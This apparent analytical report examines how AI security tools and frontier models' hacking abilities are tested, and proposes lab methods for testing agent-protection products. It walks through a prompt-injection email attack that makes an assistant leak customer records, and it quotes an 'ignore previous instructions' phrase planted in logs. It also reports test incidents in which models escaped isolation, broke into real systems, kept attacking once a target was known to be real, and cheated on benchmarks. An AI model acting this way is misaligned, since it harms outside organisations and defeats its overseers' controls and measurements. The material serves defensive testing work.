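### Mozilla, Cloudflare and XBOW

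Anthropic's May update also cites results from organisations that used Mythos Preview themselves. All of them depended on Anthropic for access to the unreleased model.

| Organisation | Result | False positives | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 271 security bugs fixed in Firefox 150 | No rate given | Early access, after earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | Better than human testers in its team's opinion, but no number | Glasswing partner |
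| XBOW | A "significant step up" on its own web exploit benchmark | "Absolutely unprecedented precision" for the amount of text processed, but no number | Access as an outside tester |

Mozilla's evidence is by far the best of the three. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a system in which many copies of the model each search one file, write a test case for any suspected bug and run it. The system discards findings that the model can't reproduce. Mozilla then removes duplicates, and engineers assess and patch the rest. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, and it published a dozen bug reports earlier than usual so that outsiders could judge their quality.

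More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A company is unlikely to have that many people spend weeks fixing bugs that don't exist, even if it might exaggerate a little to please a partner.

Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when the browser crashes in a way that an attacker could plausibly exploit, and it doesn't usually build an exploit to confirm this. It says that one such bug normally isn't enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to get through several layers of defence. Some of the published examples assume that the attacker has already broken through one of these layers.

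Anthropic says that the 271 bugs are more than ten times what Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 148, which The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* puts at 22. (That count presumably leaves out many of the 112 bugs because they had no security consequences.) But Mozilla credits both better models and a much better system for directing them, so the increase can't show how much better the new model is. Measuring that would require running both models in the same system, on the same version of Firefox.

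The other two results are weaker evidence. Cloudflare's team gave no numbers to support its claim that the model raises fewer false alarms than human testers, so nobody can check the claim, though it may well be right. XBOW sells automated security testing, so it knows the subject well but also benefits when people believe that AI models are good at it. Anthropic calls XBOW independent, and XBOW did run its own benchmark, but Anthropic chose which of XBOW's phrases to quote.

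Until May, Glasswing's rules required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). Partners can now publish whatever findings they choose if they follow responsible disclosure practices, but they don't have to publish any. A partner that found little has no obvious reason to announce it.

### Safe code that looks risky

Mozilla's system works well partly because many browser bugs involve memory errors, which make a program crash. Software can detect the crash, so the model gets a clear answer about whether it was right. Many flaws in the retailer's website wouldn't crash anything. For example, if one customer can open another's order by changing a number in the web address, the site still appears to work normally.

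AWS built its Deception Benchmark, the September test described earlier, to cover flaws that are hard to judge. Its 14,822 code samples span 16 programming languages and more than 70 types of weakness. In one example, a web page passes a visitor's input to a database. The page looks vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, but the sample is safe because the code keeps the input from running as a command.

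Of the scored samples, 6,988 come in vulnerable and safe versions that differ by a small change. In the other 2,707, the code stays the same but its surroundings differ. For example, a network rule might block the attack in only one version. AWS reports that models did worse on these samples because they flagged the code and ignored the rule next to it.

Reviewers who couldn't see each other's answers checked the labels several times, and AWS removed disputed samples from the scored set. People then checked 100 random scored samples and found no errors, though a check of that size could miss an error rate of 2%.

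AWS tested 12 models from five providers with both the plain prompt and the one that demanded proof of an exploit. It suggests that a tool for real use should flag less than 10% of safe code and miss less than 10% of vulnerabilities. No model managed both. These are some of the results that the earlier discussion left out:

| Model | Safe code flagged, plain prompt | Flaws missed, plain prompt | Safe code flagged, proof required | Flaws missed, proof required |
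|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best accuracy with both prompts. This may be because it understands code better, but the design could also have helped it, since a model that AWS used to filter out easy samples would be at a disadvantage against one that AWS didn't use.

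In a smaller test from May 2026, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* found false positive rates of 15% to 46% on 150 samples. These results suit the paper's argument for specialised security models, but they also cast doubt on AWS's claim to have been the first to measure this problem.

A model that flags 92.5% of AWS's safe samples could still be useful inside a scanner. AWS had each model examine the code only once, while Mozilla's system can run the program and discard any findings it can't reproduce. The retailer should therefore ask whether a scanner can test its findings on a running copy of the website, with the same network rules and settings as the real one. However, when AWS required proof, all 12 models raised fewer false alarms but missed more real flaws.

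## Tests of the underlying models by governments and contractors

Government testers don't sell security products, and AI developers often give them new models before public release. But they mostly test how well a model can attack computer systems. They rarely test how well a product protects the company that buys it, so their work is unlikely to provide the independent checking the retailer needs.

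### What public bodies test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, evaluates advanced AI models and publishes many of its results. Since 2024 it has reported on models' hacking skills, safeguards against misuse, and the monitors that AI developers use to watch their own models. Its list of publications doesn't include a comparison of commercial AI firewalls or alert agents.

This focus makes sense for a government, which has to decide whether a new model is dangerous enough to restrict and has much less reason to help a retailer choose between two vendors.

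One exception is *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study of the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's work on using the strongest models to defend government systems. This is closer to what the retailer wants to know, but the government was trying out models for its own use, not ranking products on sale.

Tests of a model can also be a poor guide to the tools people build with it. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone could become a potent hacking tool once connected to other software. The same applies to defence, as Tsegai and colleagues found when they redesigned an alert agent without changing its model.

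### The US framework

The American tests come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the order assigns them to the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, which act through agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that developers don't need a licence or government approval to release a model.

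The White House finished the framework in August, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI and Google were also invited. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that the White House hadn't confirmed at that point which companies would take part.

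Outsiders will learn very little from these tests. Officials briefed the companies privately on August 4 and don't plan to release the framework's details, according to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI's earlier testing agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) didn't provide for public transparency either.

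Keeping the test cases secret makes sense, as it does in tests of AI firewalls. But the government could explain its scoring, or say which models crossed the threshold, without releasing any cases.

It's also unclear how voluntary the tests will be. The Center for AI Safety warns that the government may enforce them, since it has already tried several times to restrict access to advanced models. After the suspension of Claude Mythos 5, developers might not feel free to refuse.

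The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers defensive products in a different part. It directs CISA to expand federal programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools. CISA must also help federal agencies, state and local authorities and others get security tools, but they can't use a benchmark of hacking ability to determine which tools work.

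### Proposals for stronger evidence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the framework because the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a technical mistake, nobody outside the process has the information to catch it.

The federation's first proposal is that federally funded research centres act as third-party assessors. MITRE runs one of them. Their contracts restrict outside business, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP.

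This would be an improvement, because a second team of experts could find errors in the benchmark. But the centres that the federation names have contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the AI developers.

The federation's other proposal is that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. The federation intends the criteria for companies that run critical infrastructure, but they could also help testing labs. If NIST counted product testing as a qualifying function, a lab would have a clear basis for requesting access, which it lacks under Anthropic's current rules.

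Neither proposal would produce a detection rate for the retailer's alert agent, and nor would OpenAI's policy blueprint.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

AISI publishes much more than the US government plans to. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones.

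AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for the hardest test network so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no weak path for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

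The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave them no instructions on how to do it.

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and its median run took about three times as long. The model succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs are independent, AISI can be 95% confident that the model's true success rate on this network is at least 78%.

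AISI also listed many differences between the test and a real attack, summarised in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Most of them made the models' job easier, but some probably made it harder.

| Condition | Likely effect on the models |
|---|---|
| Their safeguards against hacking were off | Easier than for a member of the public using the same model |
| Automated endpoint protection ran, but no person or AI agent responded to attacks | Easier |
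| A setup error let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones | Easier |
| One of Windows' built-in protections was off | Easier |
| The network had no real users and no clutter from old systems | Probably harder |
| No human expert guided them | Harder |
| The company used no cloud services | Unclear |

The setup error matters a good deal because it removed one of the barriers the models should have had to overcome. AISI would have to fix the error and repeat the test to find out how much it helped the models. It doesn't explain the whole result, though, since the models still had to defeat the defences inside the network.

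AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability. A model can reach that level in two ways, one of which is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. What the models did in Zero Energy fits that description fairly well.

### What the result means for a product

Zero Energy is useful evidence about the attackers the retailer's products may face. In April, the best model beat a weakly defended network in fewer than half of its attempts, and by November a newer model beat a hardened network every time. A product that did well against the AI-assisted attacks of early 2026 may therefore do worse now.

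Criminals can't simply rent these models with the safeguards off, but open-weight models with similar abilities may be available soon. In the summer, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra dates from about September 2026, so if the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027.

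But the results measure the attacker's success, time and cost, not the performance of any security product. The models' success in Zero Energy doesn't show that its endpoint protection failed, because such products often rely on somebody acting on their alerts, and nobody in the test could. If a product had raised a clear alert two hours into a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, a real security team would have had about 13 hours to respond.

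A tester could turn Zero Energy into a product test by adding an alert agent and repeating the attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time without one, so if it then succeeded in only six of 12 runs, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The tester would also have to add users doing ordinary work, because an agent could stop the attacks by locking every account.

### When tests reached real companies

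In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into real systems during tests that should have stayed isolated. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that several models got around the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity.

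OpenAI was running the tests itself, and it accepts that the incident "should never have occurred". An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't grasp its significance, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

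OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the investigation. Because the two companies are partners, the separate report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, is probably better independent evidence. That report covers only the models' behavior, not the whole security failure.

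OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. All six involved a test environment run by Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

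Anthropic says that both companies could have prevented the incidents with better checks, and that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that a target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

AISI also had an incident while comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on so that the models would have the same access as a capable human attacker. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but the developer refused it, and AISI has found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

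### Isolation and honest scores

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so even thousands of tests without a problem are weak evidence that an environment is safe. Anthropic now recommends checking every possible route to the internet before a test and watching the logs while it runs. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have helped.

Isolating the test environment will be harder for product testers than for model testers. If a product runs in its vendor's cloud, a lab that cuts off the internet also cuts off the product. The lab would have to allow the connections the product needs and block the rest.

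The incidents also cast doubt on some of the scores. According to OpenAI, its models were largely trying to cheat on the ExploitGym benchmark by finding the answers elsewhere. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other during the incident. Testers should therefore remove impossible tasks, or at least give the model an acceptable way to give up.

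In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its own evaluations of hacking ability, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's tests. A grader that checks only the final answer may give full marks to a model that looked the answer up, so someone also has to read at least some of the records of what the model did.

### Liability and reporting

Nobody has explained who would pay if a test caused serious damage. Anthropic's statement about responsibility concerns fixing its processes and doesn't promise compensation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

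A large AI developer could probably absorb the cost of an accident, but a small testing lab might not be able to, especially if OpenAI's access terms made it cover OpenAI's damages too. The retailer has a similar problem if it hires people to stage attacks during its trial. If those testers use AI models and an attack spreads to a supplier, the retailer will want to have already agreed by contract who pays.

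The case for reporting incidents is much clearer. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and it found them only because OpenAI had reported incidents publicly. Anthropic started looking on July 23 and identified all three within a day. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 of its old test records for similar behaviour.

Testers also can't rely on victims to alert them. Three organisations were affected, including a security company. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed the activity.

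Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and regular, mandatory independent testing (The National, 2026). Mandatory disclosure seems right for incidents that affect outsiders. The developers deserve credit for publishing what they found, but a company with a more embarrassing incident could stay silent. The rule should also cover contractors and government testers, since their tests can reach the internet too.

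### Reliance on a few contractors

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Irregular was involved in incidents at all three developers. Anthropic confirms this for its own cases. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face tests as internal and doesn't mention Irregular in its August account, so Ofonagoro may be referring to a different OpenAI incident.

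Irregular's work is clearly important to several testers at once. It has also done research with AISI on how much computing budget a hacking test needs. And OpenAI's models were still among those it assessed after the summer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's success rates on attacks against real software and hardware, compared with those of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
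|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. That could be due to chance if each group had few challenges, or Irregular may have misjudged which ones are hard. If every developer used the same set, such a mistake would affect all their results, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

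SpecterOps has a similar position in the UK. Besides Zero Energy, it designed and built earlier networks for AISI, and a flyer for its training business quotes AISI's thanks (SpecterOps, 2026). This is not improper, but AISI results on two networks are less independent of each other than they seem if the same firm helped build both.

Sharing a contractor can reduce the chance that a setup error occurs. Suppose that each test environment has a 5% chance of a serious setup error. If three developers use separate environments, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 14%. If they all use the same environment, the chance is 5%, but an error affects all three. A contractor with many clients may also get better at avoiding errors by learning from each of them.

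Few firms can do this work, so dropping Irregular after one failure would probably have made testing worse. Bringing in more testers would be better. The federation's proposal would help, because the federal research centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Until then, a developer that relies on one contractor could have a second one repeat a sample of the tests in a separate environment.

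## What an independent test of an agentic security tool would require

More testers will help buyers only if those testers have sound methods. The *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* are a good starting point, though they cover only products that protect agents. AMTSO (2026) said in June that its newest working group had developed the draft "at speed", and AMTSO took public comments until July 20. Its *Documents* page lists September 2 as the adoption date. The adopted version may differ from the June draft, so a tester should check the draft's rules against it.

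Suppose the retailer gives its staff an email assistant that can read incoming mail, look up customer records and send replies. A supplier emails to ask about a late delivery. The email also contains instructions, in white text on a white background below the question, to send the customer records to an outside address. The retailer is considering an agent-protection product that should stop this, and a testing lab wants to find out whether it does.

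### Making sure the attack works

The lab builds a copy of the assistant with invented customer records and sets up the outside mailbox itself, because AMTSO rules out real customer data, real passwords and systems that the tester doesn't control. The lab counts a breach if at least one customer record arrives in that mailbox. Before starting, it writes down the employee's request, the hidden text, the assistant's tools, the expected harm and where the product could reasonably intervene.

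The lab then runs the attack without the product. If the assistant can't be made to send the records, the case isn't a valid attack, and the lab shouldn't count it for or against any product. The lab also checks that the assistant can answer an ordinary supplier's email, because an assistant with broken email couldn't send the records.

One successful attack isn't enough, because a model may behave differently each time. If an attack works in only 5% of unprotected runs, a product that does nothing has a 36% chance of getting through 20 runs without a breach. If the attack works half the time, that chance falls to about one in a million. AMTSO sets no minimum success rate, but a lab could reasonably require 50%.

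### Recording the model, settings and permissions

A result applies to one particular setup, so the lab keeps the setup fixed and records it:

- the assistant's software and version
- the model, its version, its standing instructions and its safety settings
- the sampling settings, which control how much the model's answers vary
- the product's version, its policy settings and where it connects to the assistant
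- the tools, data and permissions that the assistant has

An assistant's permissions can matter more than the security product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, uses nearly the same email example. The attack needs an assistant that reads messages from strangers, has access to private data and can send messages out. If the retailer allowed outgoing mail only to approved recipients, this attack would fail even without a security product.

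The lab should therefore run the attack with the assistant's normal permissions and again with tighter ones. If the tighter permissions stop the attack, the retailer could avoid paying for a product that does the same. But they would also prevent the assistant from replying to new customers, and an attacker who had taken over an approved supplier's mailbox could still receive the records.

### Running the whole chain

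The assistant opens the email, passes the text to its model, looks up the records, writes a message and sends it. The lab lets each run finish, even if the product raises an alert at the start, because blocking the outgoing message still counts as prevention.

The lab relies on evidence it can observe, such as the contents of the mailbox and a record of each tool the assistant used. If the customer records are in the mailbox, the lab counts the run as a breach, even if the product's dashboard shows "blocked".

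Some runs will be hard to judge. AMTSO counts an attack as prevented if the product stopped or "materially disrupted" the harm. Suppose the product cuts the connection after 40 of 5,000 customer records have leaked. It has prevented most of the harm, but not all of it. The lab should decide how to treat such runs before it sees any results. The simplest rule is to count any leaked record as a breach and report how many leaked.

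Approval prompts raise a similar problem. A product may ask the employee whether to send the message, and AMTSO accepts this as a form of prevention. Suppose that in 100 runs a product blocks 60 attacks automatically, asks the employee about 30 and misses 10. If the tester rejects every prompt, the product prevents 90 attacks. If real employees approve a third of the prompts without reading them and reject the rest, it prevents 80, and the number of breaches doubles from 10 to 20. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people passively click through may create only an illusion of oversight. The lab should therefore report automatic blocks and approval prompts separately, as AMTSO recommends, and could test the prompts on real office workers.

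### Sorting the outcomes

AMTSO sorts each run into one of six classes.

| Class | What happens in the email example |
|---|---|
| Prevented | The product removes the hidden text, blocks the lookup or stops the outgoing message |
| Detected but not prevented | The product raises an alert, but the records reach the outsider |
| Model refusal | The assistant declines to send the records, and the product did nothing to cause this |
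| Model recognition | The assistant remarks that the email looks suspicious but sends the records anyway |
| Missed or successful attack | The records reach the outsider and the product does nothing |
| Inconclusive | The lab can't tell what happened, for example because the mail server crashed |

Keeping detection separate from prevention avoids the problem with SecureIQLab's single score for AI firewalls. But the classes don't cover every outcome. For example, the assistant may answer the supplier's question and ignore the hidden text without comment. That run is closest to a model refusal, since the records stayed where they were and the product did nothing, but another lab might call it inconclusive. Labs should agree on a rule for such cases, or their results won't be comparable.

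The product gets no credit when the model refuses, because the retailer would have got that refusal without buying the product. If the assistant refuses in eight of 20 unprotected runs and sends the records in the other 12, counting refusals would give a product that does nothing a score of 40%.

A product can also cause a refusal, for example by adding a warning to the email telling the model not to trust it. AMTSO allows credit if the product demonstrably caused the refusal. The lab can't show this from a single run, but it can compare total refusals with and without the product. If they rise from eight in 20 runs without it to 19 in 20 with it, the product probably deserves credit for about 11 of the 19.

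The rule lowers the prevention rate of products that act after the assistant, and labs should correct for this. For example, Product A filters incoming email and removes the hidden text in 18 of 20 runs. The assistant refuses one of the two attacks that A misses and obeys the other. Product B checks outgoing messages. The assistant refuses eight of 20 attacks before B can act, and B blocks 11 of the other 12. A's prevention rate is 90% and B's is only 55%, yet each let through one breach. The lab should therefore publish the number of breaches next to the prevention rate, and also report that B blocked 11 of the 12 attacks that reached it.

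A test also needs a rule for inconclusive runs, because a lab could improve a product's score by leaving them out. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs. It gives some results in three ways: excluding the failed runs, counting them all as safe, and counting them all as successful attacks. If a lab had six breaches and eight inconclusive runs out of 100, the breach rate under these three methods would be 6.5%, 6% and 14%.

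*PACE* (2026), which tests a way of limiting what agents can do, reports technical failures as a separate rate and excludes any result with more than 5% of them from its main table. This limit is sensible when the test equipment causes the failures, but if the product keeps crashing the assistant, the lab should report that as a fault in the product.

### Running harmless tasks too

A product that blocked all outgoing email would stop every attack in this test, so the lab also includes harmless tasks that resemble the attack. An employee might ask the assistant to send 200 customers' addresses to the retailer's delivery company, or to summarise a training email that quotes a hidden instruction as a warning. AMTSO's examples include authorised bulk exports and an analyst's ordinary database queries.

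The lab reports false positives separately from the attack results and says how serious each one is. Blocking the addresses could stop 200 deliveries, while blocking the summary would waste a few minutes. The lab also times the tasks with the product off, in monitoring mode, and with blocking on, because a product with no false positives could still frustrate users by delaying every email by 30 seconds.

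### Resetting memory and repeating the baseline

If the assistant remembers from the first run that a sender is dangerous, the next 19 runs won't be a fair test. The lab therefore clears the assistant's conversations, memory and files between runs, and restores the customer database and the outside mailbox.

The product may also learn from earlier runs, and the lab can't reset a product that runs in its vendor's cloud. If the product blocks the sender's address after the first attack, that block alone could stop the attack in the other 19 runs. The lab can reduce this problem by changing the sender, the outside address and the wording for each run.

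Some attacks depend on the assistant's memory. The hidden text might tell the assistant to save a rule to copy every invoice to an outside address, and nothing would leak until an employee sent an invoice a week later. To test for this, the lab has to keep the memory and check whether the assistant saved the rule and later obeyed it. AMTSO considers such tests more suitable as a supplement until its members agree on a common method.

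After the protected runs, the lab repeats the attack without the product. If the attack worked in 16 of 20 unprotected runs before the test and 15 of 20 after it, the setup probably stayed much the same. If it worked in only three of 20 afterwards, the AI developer may have changed the model during the test, and the lab can't tell how many attacks the product stopped. Alternating protected and unprotected runs throughout the test would be better, because the lab could see roughly when the change happened.

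### How many runs are enough

Clean runs can be luck, just as they can in the retailer's own trial. If the true breach rate is 14%, a product still has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 independent runs without a breach, so 20 clean runs can't rule out 14% with 95% confidence. For *n* clean runs, the highest breach rate *p* that the lab can't rule out is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The lab needs 299 clean runs to show that the breach rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same number and approximates the upper limit on the rate as three divided by the number of clean runs. A single breach raises that limit considerably.

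| Runs | Breaches | Highest breach rate the lab can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% attack success rate might be too high for the retailer. An attacker who sent 100 such emails, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting the records at least once.

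Small tests are also poor at ranking products. Suppose two equally good products each go through 20 runs and have two breaches between them. About half the time, both breaches will fall on the same product, which will look worse by chance. Similarly, 20 harmless tasks without a false positive don't rule out a false positive rate of 14%.

The formula works only if the runs are independent, and repeated runs on one email often aren't. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which tested models on security alerts, a model named flash-lite gave the same verdict in both runs on all 169 alerts when its sampling setting allowed no variation. Running such a model 299 times on one email would provide little more evidence than running it once.

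A better test uses many different attacks. If the lab runs 50 attacks six times each without a breach, it has 300 clean runs. But if repeats of an attack always turn out the same way, those 300 runs count as only 50 independent ones, and the upper limit on the breach rate is 5.8% instead of 1%. The actual limit will usually fall between the two. Wording also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns that minor changes in meaning can affect the results of current agent tests.

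Results for separate kinds of attack need even more care. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 attack cases three times, and in 27 of 30 categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. But with only about two cases per category, a change of one could move a category's success rate from 50% to 100%. The paper reports the counts and doesn't rank the categories. A lab that tests attacks through email, web pages and shared documents should do the same unless it has enough attacks of each kind.

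### When to test again

A new model can invalidate a test result because it may follow hidden instructions that the old model refused, or send the records in a form that the product doesn't recognise. Suppose an attack tells the assistant to encode the records before sending them. The old model couldn't do this, so the lab dropped the attack at the baseline stage. If the new model can, the retailer faces an attack that nobody has tested the product against. The lab should therefore keep the failed attacks and retry them after every model update.

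A full retest after every small change would cost too much, but these triggers would catch most of the important ones:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new model or model version | All baseline attacks, including those that failed before, and then the full test |
| The vendor updates the product's detection | Protected attacks and harmless tasks |
| The assistant gets a new tool, data source or permission | Every case that could involve it |
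| Somebody changes the standing instructions or safety settings | The baseline, and the full test if success rates shift |
| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | New cases based on it |
| Three months pass without a known change | A sample of about 20 protected and 20 unprotected runs |

The last trigger is included because an AI developer may change a model without changing its name. Twenty runs would miss a small shift, but they would probably reveal a drop in an attack's success rate from 80% to 30%. Each published result should also carry the date and the versions tested, so that buyers can see when it no longer applies.

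Software can do much of the routine testing. SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project* describes a project for writing custom scenarios and checking whether agents fail against known threats. The retailer could run checks like these itself whenever it changed its assistant. But tests that use a fixed set of attacks can overstate protection against attackers who adapt when an attack fails.

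### Testing agents that do security work

AMTSO's draft covers the retailer's alert agent only as something that another product might protect. A lab could use the draft to test whether a product stops attackers from hijacking the agent, but not whether the agent makes good decisions.

Suppose the hidden text works, and the email assistant starts looking up thousands of customer records. Monitoring software raises an alert, and the alert agent investigates. The agent should stop the assistant from sending mail and call a person. But it might instead close the alert, lock out the employee who received the email, or shut down the whole mail system.

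A test that measures only detection would miss the last two mistakes. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four leading models as incident-response agents and found that, whenever they acted, they correctly identified the real threat. Their weakness was restraint. These are models from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the measures remain useful:

- the share of cases in which the agent takes at least one wrong action to contain the attack
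- the ratio of wrong actions to right ones
- the share of actions for which the agent first looked up trustworthy evidence about the target
- the number of steps the agent takes before it first acts

If the agent suspends the email assistant but also locks two employees' accounts and blocks the supplier, it has taken one right action and three wrong ones. Counting wrong actions is a good start, but some disrupt far more work than others. Locking two people out for ten minutes loses 20 minutes of work, while shutting down email for 400 people for an hour loses 400 hours. The lab should therefore run the agent in a copy of a working company, with simulated staff doing ordinary jobs, and measure how much work the agent's actions stop.

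Cai and colleagues propose that agents only recommend how to contain an attack. This is safer and cheaper to test, but a lab can't observe the side effects of a recommended action unless someone carries it out.

### Permissions and undoing mistakes

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent no more access than its task requires. They also say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that an agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions or write to the logs. A lab can turn each recommendation into a test. For example, it can give the alert agent a useful but unnecessary permission and see whether the agent uses it. It can also remove a permission the agent would otherwise use and see whether it tries to get around the restriction.

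In one of the agencies' scenarios, someone asks an update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the person who asked had no authority over them. The lab could test for this by having an ordinary employee ask the alert agent to clear the mail log after the customer records have leaked. A good system would hold the request until an authorised person approved it.

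This test should give credit when the model refuses to delete the log, because the model is part of the product the retailer buys. But permissions that prevent the deletion are much more reliable than a model that usually refuses. The lab should report both how often the agent tried to delete the log and how often it succeeded. It should also repeat the test at each access level the vendor offers, because an agent that behaves well when it can only read data may behave quite differently when it can lock accounts.

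The lab should also test whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant, used to book gym classes, that removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put the customer back. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises that people should be able to review and audit an agent's actions and, where necessary, reverse them.

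To test whether an agent's actions can be reversed, the lab records the state of the system, lets the agent act, and then asks a person to undo everything the agent did. It measures how long this takes and compares the restored system with the original record. Unlocking an employee's account might take a minute. Restoring the supplier's email could be impossible if the agent permanently deleted it, and the retailer would have lost its best evidence of the attack. The lab should also repeat the test with the agent switched off, since the retailer is most likely to need to undo the agent's actions when the agent has gone wrong.

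### Evidence that attackers can write

An alert agent reads text that attackers can influence, including emails, file names and logged commands. The hidden text in the supplier's email could contain a second message, addressed to the alert agent, saying that the security team has approved the export.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested whether a model would wrongly close a case because of instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions", planted in log fields that an attacker can write to. It ran each case with and without the planted text. In one test, the text reached flash-lite in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither model closed a case because of it. In another, planted text filled every writable field in the attack's own records. Flash-lite wrongly closed one case because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini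 4 closed none.

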